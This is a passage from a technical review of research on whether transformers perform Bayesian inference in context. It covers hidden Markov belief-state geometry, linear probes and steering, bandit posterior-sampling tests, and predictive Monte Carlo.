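Here ΔL is the memorising predictor's advantage in training loss, and C_M and C_G measure the complexity of the two predictors by the compressed size of their code and data. The constants α, β and γ are fitted to the network's predictions. Early in training the complexity term outweighs the loss term, so the network generalises. As N grows, the loss term can overtake the complexity term, and the network memorises. A longer list raises C_M and delays the switch to memorising. If α were 0.5, doubling the complexity term would quadruple the N at which the switch happens.

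Wurgaft and colleagues tested this on regression, on classification, and on sequences of independent draws from K random distributions, which they call urns. In each setting they fitted the three constants on some training runs and predicted the network's behaviour in others. For regression, the formula explained 97% of the variance in the network's predictions on average, which is partly easy to achieve because the two predictors often agree. The network's measured position between the two predictors, which the researchers had not used for fitting, is stronger evidence. It had a correlation of 0.98 or higher with the predicted weight of the memorising predictor in all three settings. The complexity measure is a rough substitute for how hard a predictor is for a transformer to implement, and the experiments cover only tasks where two predictors explain most of the behaviour.

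Park and colleagues had already described networks as weighted averages of their four algorithms. They fitted the weights only on sequences from the training chains, but the same weights predicted how performance on new chains would rise and fall during training. This would be unlikely if the average just happened to fit the training data.

The formula also implies that a network should eventually memorise any finite list of tasks, as long as doing so lowers the training loss. Gibson and colleagues instead predict a finite number of tasks beyond which memorisation never takes over, because the network can't implement the better predictor. In the urn experiments, networks drifted slowly towards memorising even at high task diversity, contrary to what Raventós and colleagues had reported for regression. Both predictions concern training runs longer than anyone has carried out, and the evidence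 comes from different tasks.

Whether the generalising network is Bayesian depends on the choice of prior. Ridge regression is exactly Bayesian for the Gaussian distribution that produced the weight vectors, and Park and colleagues make the same point about bigram counting. But researchers who may choose the prior after seeing the predictions can call many predictors Bayesian. Raventós and colleagues avoid this by fixing the prior to the training distribution, and by that standard their high-diversity networks are not Bayesian. Wurgaft and colleagues add a preference for simple predictors, under which the same networks can be Bayesian. Their account is also testable, because the constants fitted on some training runs must predict the others.

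## Hidden Markov models: the posterior over hidden states

In the experiments on coins, Markov chains and regression, each sequence had its own unknown parameter or task, and the network had to infer it from the context. Shai and colleagues instead trained a transformer on sequences from one fixed process. The network can learn the rules of that process during training, so it only has to infer the process's current state from the context.

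The processes are hidden Markov models, which move at random between hidden states, with probabilities that depend only on the current state, and emit a token at every move. The tokens are noisy evidence about the hidden state. The posterior over the current hidden state, called the belief state, is a sufficient statistic for predicting future tokens. A token from 500 steps ago usually carries almost no information about the current hidden state, whereas a coin flip from 500 flips ago counts as much as the latest one when estimating the coin's bias.

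### One step of belief updating

For each token x, let T⁽ˣ⁾ be the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that the process, when in state i, emits x and moves to state j. If the row vector η is the current belief, the belief after x is

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

where **1** is a column of ones. The denominator is the probability that the old belief gave to x.

The main example in the work of Shai and colleagues is a process called Mess3, with three hidden states and the tokens A, B and C. The state stays the same with probability 0.9 and changes to each of the other two with probability 0.05. The new state then emits its own letter with probability 0.85 and each of the other letters with probability 0.075. For token A this gives the matrix

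| From state | to 1 | to 2 | to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.765 | 0.00375 | 0.00375 |
| 2 | 0.0425 | 0.0675 | 0.00375 |
| 3 | 0.0425 | 0.00375 | 0.0675 |

where 0.765, for example, is 0.9 × 0.85. Suppose all three states are equally likely and the token is A. Averaging each column gives (0.283, 0.025, 0.025), which adds up to 1/3, the probability of A. Dividing by 1/3 gives the new belief, (0.85, 0.075, 0.075).

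If B comes next, the process may have changed state in the meantime, which moves the belief to (0.773, 0.114, 0.114). Multiplying by the probabilities of B in the three states and rescaling gives (0.355, 0.593, 0.052). The same calculation for other short contexts gives:

| Context | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Probability that A comes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
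| A | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.674 |
| A A | 0.975 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.756 |
| A B | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 | 0.348 |
| B A | 0.593 | 0.355 | 0.052 | 0.504 |

The contexts A B and B A contain the same letters but lead to different beliefs, so letter counts are not sufficient.

Mess3 has three hidden states, so a belief over them is a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one state. Updating on a token maps the triangle to a smaller, distorted copy near one corner. Repeated updates place copies inside copies, so the reachable beliefs form a fractal. Mess3 is a demanding test because a network that tracked only the most likely state would not reproduce this fine structure.

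### The fractal in the residual stream

The transformer had four layers with one attention head each, a residual stream of width 64 and contexts of up to ten tokens. Shai and colleagues ran it on every possible input and fitted a linear map from the final residual stream to the three probabilities that make up the belief. The map defined a plane in the 64-dimensional space, and the activations projected onto that plane closely reproduced the fractal.

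The pattern emerged gradually during training and became more accurate as the loss fell. Shuffling the beliefs among the inputs made the fit put every point at the centre of the triangle, so the probe did not create the fractal. A linear representation was not inevitable either. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer, with weights Rick Goldstein set by hand, that predicts another of their processes perfectly without representing its beliefs linearly.

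The exact Bayesian update handles one token at a time, whereas an attention layer adds up contributions from all positions at once. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* that attention heads perform only part of the Bayesian update, in parallel. They adapted the equations for optimal prediction to the limits of attention, and the results predicted the networks' attention patterns and the vectors the heads output.

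Mess3 shows why the parallel form is only partial. Information about the hidden state fades by a factor of 0.85 per step, so an attention head could add up each token's separate effect on the belief, with weights that shrink by that factor. For the context A B, this sum is (0.51, 0.63, −0.14), while the exact belief is (0.355, 0.593, 0.052). Probabilities cannot be negative, so other parts of the network have to correct the sum.

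### Belief or next-token prediction?

The Mess3 result has a simpler explanation. If η₁ is the probability of state 1, the probability that A comes next is 0.114 + 0.659η₁, and the same formula holds for the other two letters and their states. The next-token probabilities and the belief are therefore linear functions of each other. A network trained to predict the next token has to compute those probabilities anyway, so a probe that finds them has also found the belief.

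Shai and colleagues answered this with a process called RRXOR, which repeatedly emits two random bits and then a third that is 0 if the two were equal and 1 if they differed. Suppose an observer knows where the cycle began. The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever the first bit was. But if the second bit is 0, the third bit will equal the first. A network that discarded the first bit because it doesn't help predict the second couldn't predict the third.

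RRXOR has five hidden states and 36 distinct belief states, many of which give the same next-token prediction. Across pairs of belief states, the distance between the true beliefs explained 95% of the variance in the distance between their representations in the network, while the distance between the next-token predictions explained 31%. So the activations distinguish contexts that have the same next-token prediction.

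The beliefs were linearly decodable only from the activations of all layers joined together, though, not from any single layer. This fits the view that the final layer can drop whatever the next prediction doesn't need. It is weaker evidence for a single explicit statistic, since no layer contains the whole belief in a form that a later layer could read linearly. The probe also had a lot of freedom, since four layers of width 64 give it 256 inputs and RRXOR can produce at most 512 different ten-bit strings. The shuffling and cross-validation tests the researchers describe are for Mess3.

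### The posterior and the most likely path

A network could also track the hidden states using something other than the Bayesian posterior. The Viterbi algorithm, for example, finds the single most likely path of hidden states behind a whole sequence. Zhang and colleagues trained transformers on a hidden Markov model with four states and 64 tokens, then compared how well a linear probe decodes each quantity. From the embedding after n tokens, the probe recovered the posterior over the next hidden state with 90.8% accuracy, but the Viterbi state with only 59.8%.

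Most of that gap comes from a mismatch in timing. The Viterbi state for position n + 1 depends on token n + 1, which the embedding after n tokens hasn't received. The researchers also report the accuracy one token later:

| What the probe decodes for hidden state n + 1 | From the embedding after n tokens | After n + 1 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior given the first n tokens | 90.8% | 66.6% |
| Posterior given the first n + 1 tokens | 53.2% | 86.5% |
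| State on the most likely path | 59.8% | 80.8% |

With the same evidence available, the posterior leads Viterbi by 86.5% to 80.8%. This comparison is still biased towards the posterior, because Viterbi uses the whole sequence, including later tokens. The first two rows are more informative because they show that each posterior is easiest to decode at the position where it is current, and that the older posterior becomes harder to decode once the next token has arrived. This would be expected if the network revises its belief at each token, although the 66.6% figure varied widely between runs.

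### Decoding the belief and steering with it

None of these probes shows that the network uses the belief. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, tested whether it does, using the network that Shai and colleagues had trained on Mess3. They collected its activations at the final normalisation step for all contexts of one to eight tokens and fitted linear probes for the belief. To steer with each probe, they chose a new belief, computed the smallest change in the activations that would move the probe's reading to that belief, and made the change. They then compared the network's output with the next-token distribution that the new belief implies.

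They compared three ways of finding the relevant plane in the activations. Ordinary least squares, which Shai and colleagues used, minimises only the decoding error. Ridge regression adds a penalty on large probe weights. Distributed alignment search optimises the plane directly for successful interventions rather than for decoding, so it serves as a reference for what steering can achieve.

| Method | Decoding error | Steering error | Variance of activations along the directions found |
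|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.000095 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 |
| Ridge regression | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 |
| Distributed alignment search | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 |

The least-squares probe is about 40 times more accurate than the ridge probe at decoding the belief, but steering with it hardly changes the output. The ridge probe's steering error is about 110 times smaller and almost matches that of the method trained for steering. The ridge probe's plane is 29 degrees from the reference plane, while the least-squares plane is almost perpendicular to the reference.

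### Why quiet directions mislead a probe

The cause is a familiar property of least squares. If the directions are the principal components of the activations, which are uncorrelated with one another, the probe's weight on each one is

w = covariance with the belief / (variance + λ/n)

where λ is the ridge penalty, n is the number of examples, and λ = 0 gives least squares. A direction in which the activations hardly vary has a tiny denominator, so even a minute covariance produces a large weight.

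Suppose the network uses one direction to encode the probability of a state and ignores another, much quieter one. The experimenter wants to raise the probe's reading by 0.5:

| | Direction the network uses | Quiet direction |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 4 | 0.000001 |
| Covariance with the belief | 0.4 | 0.00001 |
| Least-squares weight | 0.1 | 10 |
| Edit with least squares | 0.0005 | 0.05 |
| Ridge weight, λ/n = 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
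| Edit with ridge | 4.95 | 0.49 |

The belief changes by 0.1 for each unit along the direction the network uses, so raising it by 0.5 should take an edit of 5 units in that direction. The edit computed from the least-squares probe instead moves the activations slightly in the direction where the probe's weight is largest. This raises the probe's reading by 0.5 but doesn't change the network's output. The ridge penalty removes most of the probe's weight on the direction where it was largest, and the edit along the direction the network uses then comes close to 5 units.

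In the Mess3 network, one direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ held 91.5% of the least-squares probe's squared weight. Layer normalisation is a likely source of this direction, because it subtracts the average of a vector's entries, so its output can't vary in one direction except through rounding error. Emneby and colleagues also ran the alignment search inside the seven directions that held over 99.9% of the squared weight and found none that affects the output.

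Testing the probe on held-out data, the usual safeguard, didn't reveal the problem. On held-out contexts, the least-squares probe still decoded about ten times more accurately than the ridge probe and still failed to steer the network. When the researchers probed the language model Llama-2-7B for people's birth years, however, the least-squares probe got much worse on new names. Poor held-out accuracy is therefore a warning sign, but a probe can decode held-out data well without having found what the network uses.

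### What this means for earlier probes

The finding of Shai and colleagues still holds as a claim about information, since the activations contain the belief and least squares recovers it. But the network does not use most of the directions that make the recovered fractal so sharp, and the planes that steer correctly give visibly distorted triangles. Some distortion is expected, because the output head maps straight lines in the activations to straight lines in the log-odds of tokens, whereas the belief is linear in the probabilities.

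Other probing results should be read the same way. For instance, the probes for regression weights still show that those weights can be decoded, but a probe's own weights don't show where the network keeps the version it uses. A failed edit with an unregularised probe is also poor evidence that the network ignores a quantity. Inferring from a successful edit that the network uses a quantity needs care too, because Emneby and colleagues chose the ridge penalty by its steering error, and their theory explains why least squares can fail but doesn't guarantee that ridge succeeds.

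Their experiment also doesn't settle the objection about next-token predictions. They intervened just before the output head and measured only the next-token distribution, which determines the belief in Mess3. The ridge probe may therefore have found only the network's next-token prediction.

### Two hidden states at once

In *Beliefs in Feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) ran interventions using processes with more structure. Two random machines with hidden states take turns, and each one's output is the other's input. The transformer receives the outputs of both. Because the machines affect each other only through these visible tokens, their hidden states stay independent given the context if they start out independent. The exact posterior over both states is then the product of two separate beliefs, so storing those two beliefs is enough to represent it.

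Separate beliefs take far fewer numbers to store than a general posterior over the joint state. If both machines have three states and the one that moves second has three possible outputs, the joint posterior needs 26 numbers, while two separate beliefs need ten. The saving grows with the number of machines, because each new machine multiplies the number of joint states but only adds one more separate belief.

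Linear probes on the last layer recovered both beliefs with an R² (the share of variance explained) of at least 0.992. Ehrlich and colleagues then replaced the belief about one machine with the belief from another context and left the belief about the other machine unchanged. This moved the predictions about 98% of the way from their original values to those that Bayes' rule gives for the new pair of beliefs. Mixing the old and new beliefs produced intermediate predictions. This is good evidence that the network uses the two beliefs separately, at least for the process in the main experiment. The researchers could not steer the network's predictions for every process they tried.

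### Hidden Markov models in a language model's prompt

The networks described so far were trained on the same process they were tested on. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open language models prompts of 20,000 letters generated by hidden Markov models. Most of these processes were newly designed, and the language model has to infer both the process and its current state from the prompt. Prediction errors fell over roughly the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. In the last 5,000 positions, linear probes recovered the belief over hidden states with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99 across the 40 processes and six models.

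High R² values are weaker evidence here than they seem, because probes also did well on prompts in which each letter depended on at most the one before it. The recent letters alone reveal much of the belief. The researchers therefore measured how much better the activations predicted the belief than the exact next-token probabilities did. This surplus was positive in two of the four families of processes, and its size closely followed the theoretical prediction for each process. For Mess3 the surplus was zero, as it has to be.

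To steer the model, Balcells and colleagues reversed the regression and predicted the activations from the belief. This finds how the activations move when the belief changes, so a direction that covaries only slightly with the belief gets a small share of the edit. In the example with two directions, the edit would lie almost entirely along the one the network uses. Their edits worked best in the last third of the layers. There, the edited model's output was about as close to the prediction for the inserted belief as the unedited model's output is to the correct prediction. Inserting an unrelated belief had no such effect.

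But a change in belief usually also changes the next-token probabilities, which could account for the whole effect. The researchers therefore moved the belief in directions that leave the next prediction unchanged. Later layers carried the changed belief, but whether the change affects predictions further ahead is unclear.

*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) runs the test on text closer to ordinary language. A hidden process with eight states steers one language model's writing, and a second model trains on the text. Ridge regression recovered the belief over the eight states from the second model's activations. Its R² was within about 0.08 of that for a control model that had seen the states equally often but hadn't learned how one leads to the next. So most of the decodable belief comes from recognising the current state in recent text, and only a small part from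 knowing the transitions.

### Bayesian wind tunnels

*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) uses the term "Bayesian wind tunnel" for a task whose exact posterior is known and which has too many possible cases to memorise. In the paper's hidden Markov task, every sequence comes from a new random model with five states and five symbols. A ten-token header gives the model's transition and emission probabilities, so the network has to look these up in the context but only has to infer the hidden state.

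Their main measure is the average gap, in bits, between the entropy (uncertainty) of the network's prediction and that of the exact Bayesian prediction. In a simpler task, the network learns a random one-to-one pairing of 20 inputs with 20 outputs. After 16 pairs, four equally likely outputs remain, so the correct entropy is 2 bits. A transformer with 2.7 million weights had an average error of 0.003 bits on this task. The corresponding transformer for the hidden Markov task had an error of 0.000075 bits on sequences of 20 observations, the training length. The error rose to 0.0125 bits at 30 observations and 0.029 at 50.

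Agarwal and colleagues take the smooth rise beyond the training length as strong evidence for a recursive algorithm that works the same way at every position. But a simpler procedure that used only the last several observations could also produce it. In a random five-state model of this kind, information about the state usually fades by more than half at each step, so such a procedure would still be nearly right at position 50. The ablation results do suggest that accuracy beyond the training length depends on the method the network uses. A version without attention in the top two layers had an error of only 0.0016 bits at the training length but 0.56 bits at 30 observations.

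The researchers then compared four architectures. Mamba is a recurrent design in which the current input controls how the fixed-size memory changes. The feed-forward network receives the whole context at once and has neither attention nor memory. In the third task, recall, the model must produce the item that appeared with a given cue.

| Architecture | One-to-one pairing, error in bits | Hidden Markov model, error in bits | Recall accuracy |
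|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| Feed-forward | 1.85 | 0.40 | chance level |

Agarwal and colleagues conclude from this that LSTMs can accumulate a fixed statistic, such as the set of outputs already used, but not a belief that must change as the state changes. The LSTM may instead have failed because it also had to store the rules from the header and apply them at every step. Shai and colleagues cite work by Keenan Pepper in which recurrent networks represented the beliefs of Mess3 and RRXOR, whose rules are fixed, so the networks can store them in their weights.

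The very small errors should also be read with some caution. The transformer's error on the hidden Markov task is 0.049 bits in this table, about 650 times the headline figure. The researchers attribute this to a smaller model, but the two models are nearly the same size, at 2.7 and 2.68 million weights. They also report an average Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.00011 nats from the exact posterior and an average total variation distance of 0.018. These two figures conflict, because a divergence that small limits the average distance to less than 0.01.

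It is also unclear what the network was trained to predict. One passage describes the target as the posterior over hidden states, and another as the next observation. If it was the posterior, the experiment shows that a transformer can learn to compute a belief when trained to output it. The experiment would show that next-token prediction is enough only if the target was the next observation. Either way, the evidence for the transformer's hidden Markov task is mostly about outputs, since the researchers did not decode the belief over the five states from its activations.

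### A belief split between direction and length

*Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes*, the study of a hidden cause with two noisy effects, gives the most detailed account of how a network computes such a posterior. The tokens for the cause and its effects come in groups of three, in random order. One effect shifts the log-odds of the cause by λ = log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that an effect agrees with the cause. Two effects that agree with each other shift the log-odds by 2λ.

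The researchers trained 45 networks on three sets of tokens, with p equal to 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. The direction that carries the evidence held only three values, rather than the five one would expect (−2λ, −λ, 0, λ and 2λ). Attention in these networks averages the two effects, so two effects that agree land at the same point as a single effect, and two that disagree cancel out. The coordinate therefore encodes which value the evidence favours but not how much evidence there is.

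The final normalisation step supplies the missing count. Besides the evidence, each token's vector carries a component that identifies which of the three variables it belongs to. These three components sum to zero, so the average of any two is minus half of the third, and the residual vector becomes shorter when a second token arrives. Normalisation divides by the vector's size, so a shorter vector amplifies the evidence. After two effects that agree, the log-odds are close to 2λ.

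The vector therefore contains the full statistic, but a probe for the log-odds along the evidence direction would miss it. One part of the vector encodes the sign of the evidence, and the vector's length encodes the amount. This encoding also explains an error in one set of tokens for each network, where the researchers had withheld training on the cause after both effects. In that set, the vector shrank only 67% as much as in the others, and the log-odds after two effects fell short of 2λ.

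Intervening on this coordinate precisely tested whether the model uses it, because Bayes' rule determines how far each prediction should move. With p = 0.8, an edit that raises the odds of the cause from 4:1 to 16:1 should raise the probability that the unseen effect agrees from 0.68 to 0.76. Both predictions followed the curve given by Bayes' rule as the researchers added evidence in steps. If the direction encoded only the next prediction of the cause, we would not expect editing it to change the prediction of the other effect by the right amount.

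## Bandits: testing whether only the sufficient statistic matters

Invariance tests change the context without changing its sufficient statistic. They need only a network's outputs, whereas interventions require access to its activations. Chen and colleagues ran such tests on bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses one of several options, called arms, and receives a random reward. Each arm has its own average reward, which the learner doesn't know at first. Trying an unfamiliar arm may bring less reward, but a learner that never does so may miss the best arm. The usual measure of performance is regret, the expected reward lost by not always choosing the best arm.

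Thompson sampling is a standard Bayesian method for this problem. In each round it draws one set of average rewards from the posterior and chooses the arm that is best in that draw. It therefore chooses each arm with a probability equal to the posterior probability that the arm is best, as *Ensemble Sampling* (2017) points out.

Suppose two arms each give a reward of 1 or 0, with uniform priors on their probabilities of giving 1. Arm A has given 1, 0 and 1, and arm B is untried. A's posterior is Beta(3,2), with mean 0.6. B's probability is still uniform, so it falls below any value θ between 0 and 1 with probability θ. The probability that A is the better arm therefore equals A's posterior mean, and Thompson sampling chooses A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4.

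### A transformer trained to name the best arm

Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023) introduced the Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT) in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*. For each training example, they drew a new bandit, generated a context of up to 500 choices and rewards, and trained the network to predict the best arm, which they knew because they had built the bandit. Under log loss, the best possible output is the posterior probability that each arm is best. Sampling an arm from the output of a perfectly trained network is therefore Thompson sampling, although they did not train the network to explore.

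The proof of this equivalence assumes that the network fits the training distribution exactly and that the choices in each context depended only on what the chooser had observed. If an expert who knew the best arm had made the choices, they would themselves be evidence, because the most frequently chosen arm would probably be the best regardless of its observed rewards. A DPT trained on contexts biased towards the best arm did behave differently. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) describes the equivalence as rigorously proved, but the proof applies to the ideal network and doesn't establish how closely a trained one approximates it.

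Lin, Bai and Mei (2024), in *Transformers as Decision Makers*, showed that the transformer architecture can approximate Thompson sampling for linear bandits, where the reward depends linearly on known features of each arm. They constructed transformers that use accelerated gradient descent to find the ridge estimate, then compute a matrix square root, which is needed to draw from the Gaussian posterior around that estimate.

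Lee and colleagues tested DPT on five-armed bandits, with mean rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. A four-layer DPT matched the regret of Thompson sampling. On linear bandits with ten arms and two hidden parameters, DPT nearly matched an algorithm that received the arms' features, even though its training contexts came from a sampler that ignored the linear structure. A Bayesian predictor would also exploit this structure, because it makes a reward from one arm evidence about the others.

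### Two conditions for posterior sampling

Chen and colleagues call a network a posterior sampler if some prior and some fixed rule K reproduce its action probabilities π for every context D:

π(a | D) = ∫ K(a | θ) p(θ | D) dθ

For Thompson sampling, K(a | θ) is 1 if arm a is best under θ and 0 otherwise. The prior does not have to match the training distribution.

One consequence is that two contexts with the same posterior must produce the same action probabilities. With Gaussian rewards of known variance σ², the likelihood of the context is proportional to

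exp{ Σₐ (μₐSₐ − ½μₐ²Nₐ)/σ² }

where μₐ is the unknown average of arm a, Nₐ the number of times it was chosen, and Sₐ its total reward. The counts and totals are therefore sufficient. They are also sufficient for rewards of 0 or 1. For linear bandits the sufficient statistic is smaller still, consisting of the same data moments as in linear regression.

The other consequence is the martingale property: the present prediction equals the average of later predictions over data that the network generates itself. Since π(a | D) is the posterior average of K(a | θ), averaging over m simulated steps gives

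E[π(a | Dₙ₊ₘ) | Dₙ] = E[ E[K(a | θ) | Dₙ₊ₘ] | Dₙ ] = E[K(a | θ) | Dₙ] = π(a | Dₙ)

The middle step is the rule that averaging a more informed average returns the less informed one. In the two-arm example, the next reward can change the probability of choosing A in four ways:

| Simulated choice | Reward | Probability of that reward | New probability of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.6 | 0.667 |
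| A | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| B | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| B | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Whichever arm the simulation chooses, the average of the new probabilities is 0.6. This condition does not assume anything about the form of the likelihood, but the simulated rewards must come from the network's own posterior predictive.

### The invariance tests

Chen and colleagues changed contexts in two ways. Sorting puts the action–reward pairs in ascending order of reward. Replacement keeps the actions but gives each arm new rewards, equal to its average reward plus uniform noise shifted to sum to zero. If an arm's rewards were 0.9, 0.2 and 0.7, the new ones might be 1.3, 0.1 and 0.4, which also total 1.8. Only sorting is possible when rewards must be 0 or 1.

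Each test used 5,000 new bandits with one context each, and checked whether the average change in every arm's probability was zero. The 56 tests on DPT covered Gaussian, Bernoulli and linear bandits, several context lengths, and contexts from either a separate policy or the network's own choices. All 56 rejected invariance at the 5% level, and the largest p-value was 0.0002.

The DPT in these tests used learned position encodings, whereas Lee and colleagues left them out and, except for linear bandits, shuffled the training contexts. This difference may cause some of the sensitivity to sorting, so Chen and colleagues also trained a version that cannot respond to order, with no position encodings, attention in both directions, and an average over positions at the end. Sorting then had no effect, but every replacement test still rejected, so order sensitivity doesn't explain the failures.

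The uniform noise used in replacement has a variance of 1/3, compared with 0.09 in training. A Bayesian who knew the variance would ignore this, but one who was unsure of it would infer a noisier bandit and hold weaker beliefs about every arm. For the unsure Bayesian, the sufficient statistic also includes the sum of squared rewards, which replacement changes. The result is therefore evidence against exact inference under the training distribution, where the variance was fixed, but not against every kind of Bayesian inference.

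### The martingale tests

DPT outputs only actions, so it can't simulate its own future. Chen and colleagues therefore built two variants that also predict rewards. DPT′ predicts the best arm and a reward from that arm. GDPT learns from Thompson sampling histories and predicts the next choice and its reward. Both variants failed all their invariance tests. For each martingale test, the researchers fixed one starting context and simulated 5,000 continuations. All 80 tests on DPT′ rejected the martingale property, as did 78 of the 80 on GDPT.

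The DPT′ result is weak evidence about whether the model is Bayesian, because even a network that did exact Bayesian inference would fail this test. The simulation treats the predicted reward as the result of an ordinary choice, but DPT′ has learned to predict an arm's reward given that the arm is the best. In the two-arm example, B gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5, but this rises to 0.75 given that B is the better arm. Adding these inflated rewards to the context lowers the average probability of choosing A from 0.6 to about 0.57 after one step.

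GDPT avoids this problem but may have another in Gaussian bandits. The Thompson sampler used by Lee and colleagues assumed a bell-shaped prior, although the arms' true mean rewards were drawn from a uniform distribution. If GDPT learned from such a sampler, a perfect copy would choose arms under the bell-shaped prior and predict rewards under the uniform one, which would also break the martingale property.

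Bernoulli bandits give the cleanest test because the standard Beta prior can match the training distribution exactly. All 15 tests rejected the hypothesis of an exact martingale when the starting contexts came from a separate policy, and 13 of 15 did when the contexts came from GDPT's own choices. Five of those 13 rejections had p-values between 0.01 and 0.05. This is fair evidence against an exact martingale, though each test applies only to the context it started from.

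### How large are the departures?

A p-value depends on both the size of an effect and the number of observations. Suppose sorting raises an arm's probability by 0.003 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.01 across contexts. With five arms, the p-value would be about 10⁻⁹⁵ for 5,000 contexts and about 4 × 10⁻⁹ for 500.

The formula for the test makes it possible to work back from the p-values to a standardised effect: the average change divided by its standard deviation across contexts, for whichever combination of arms makes this ratio largest. For contexts that a separate policy collected, the tests on DPT imply these values:

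| Network and bandit | Change to the context | Shortest contexts | Longest contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPT, Gaussian | Sorted | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| DPT, Gaussian | Replaced | 0.46 | above 0.53 |
| DPT, Bernoulli | Sorted | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| DPT, linear | Sorted | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| DPT, linear | Replaced | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| Order-invariant DPT, Gaussian | Replaced | 0.18 | above 0.53 |

The shortest contexts have 50 pairs (25 for linear bandits) and the longest have 500 (200 for linear bandits). The effects are systematic and don't fade as evidence accumulates. But they don't measure how much the probability changes, because an effect of 0.3 could come from an average shift of 0.003 with a standard deviation of 0.01 or an average shift of 0.06 with a standard deviation of 0.2.

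Chen and colleagues measure one distance in units of probability, the total variation distance between a network's action probabilities and those of Thompson sampling. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences over the arms. They plot it as curves and describe it only as positive. An exact posterior sampler could also show a positive distance if the reference sampler used a slightly wrong prior.

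In Gaussian bandits, GDPT and DPT′ both failed the invariance tests, but GDPT's regret closely followed that of Thompson sampling, and DPT′ chose arms about as well as Thompson sampling when given fixed contexts. Good choices are weak evidence of a correct posterior. For instance, a network that takes the most probable arm makes the same choice whether its probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4 or 0.9 and 0.1.

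### Exact and approximate sufficiency

Both changes also produce contexts that almost never occur in training. If a policy picks arms at random, the 50 rewards of a Gaussian context arrive in ascending order once in about 3 × 10⁶⁴ contexts. Fewer than one in 8,000 sets of ten rewards from one arm vary as much as the replacement noise. Errors on contexts this rare add almost nothing to the training loss, so DPT could fail all of these tests and still be close to Bayesian on its training distribution.

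Gaussian rewards allow a fairer replacement. Because the counts and totals are sufficient, an experimenter can redraw the individual rewards without knowing the true averages. The experimenter draws Gaussian noise with the training standard deviation of 0.3, shifts it to sum to zero within each arm, and adds it to that arm's observed average reward. The experimenter then shuffles the arm-reward pairs. For contexts from a random policy, the new context has exactly the same distribution as the original.

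The average change would then be useless as a test, because the original and altered contexts have the same distribution and the changes average to zero for any network, whether or not it is invariant. Chen and colleagues chose unnatural changes for this reason. With natural changes, the experimenter has to measure the average *size* of the change, for example the total variation distance between the two outputs, and compare it with the distance between outputs for contexts whose statistics differ. If the first distance were 0.01 and the second 0.3, the counts and totals would be approximately sufficient for the network's behaviour, even though a large enough sample would reject exact sufficiency.

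The log loss penalizes such departures. If the exact posterior probability is 0.6, and the network outputs 0.55 on one context and 0.65 on an equally common one with the same statistic, its excess loss is only about 0.005 nats. Conversely, an average excess loss of 0.005 nats limits the average total variation distance from the exact posterior to 0.05. With five arms and the true uniform prior, the exact posterior is easy to compute numerically, so the network's loss could easily be compared with that of the exact posterior. This comparison would also detect a network whose output depends only on the statistic but is the wrong function of it.

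Such approximation can be enough for good decisions. *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (2024) performs Thompson sampling with a sequence model that has no explicit posterior. The model simulates every reward the learner has not observed, and the learner chooses the arm with the highest average in the completed table. The error in the posterior samples depends on the model's excess prediction loss, whatever policy collected the history. *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (2025) extends the method to choices that depend on side information, such as user features.

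### Recovering a posterior from simulated data

The same idea can show what a trained network implicitly believes. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* uses a technique called predictive Monte Carlo, which needs only the network's predictions. For a coin, it works as follows:

1. Give the network a context and sample the next flip from its prediction.
2. Add that flip to the context, sample another, and continue for several hundred flips.
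3. Record the fraction of heads in the whole sequence, real flips included.
4. Repeat from the original context many times and collect the fractions.

The fractions differ between runs because early simulated flips influence later predictions. If the network's predictions define an exchangeable process, then by de Finetti's theorem the flips in each run behave like flips of a coin with a fixed bias, and the long-run fraction converges to that bias. Across runs, the biases are distributed according to the network's implicit posterior, or its implicit prior if the runs start from an empty context.

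The method can distinguish beliefs that produce the same prediction. The two earlier contexts, four heads in five flips and six heads in ten, both give a prediction of 0.4, but the simulated fractions would have a standard deviation of about 0.12 after the first and 0.11 after the second.

In the paper's coin experiment, the training prior was uniform and the context contained 5 heads in 32 flips, so the exact posterior was Beta(6,28). A thousand runs of 450 simulated flips closely reproduced this posterior, and runs from an empty context reproduced the uniform prior. Stopping at 450 flips lowers the exact standard deviation only from 0.064 to 0.062.

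For regression, the experimenter supplies random inputs, the network generates the labels, and the experimenter records the least-squares weight vector. For Markov chains, the experimenter records the table of transition frequencies. Networks trained on a short list of tasks had an implicit prior concentrated on that list. As the number of training tasks increased, the recovered posterior moved towards the posterior under the full distribution from which the tasks were drawn. At intermediate task diversity, it first approached that posterior during training and later moved away. Raventós and colleagues, among others, had inferred these shifts from predictions, and predictive Monte Carlo detects them in the posterior itself.

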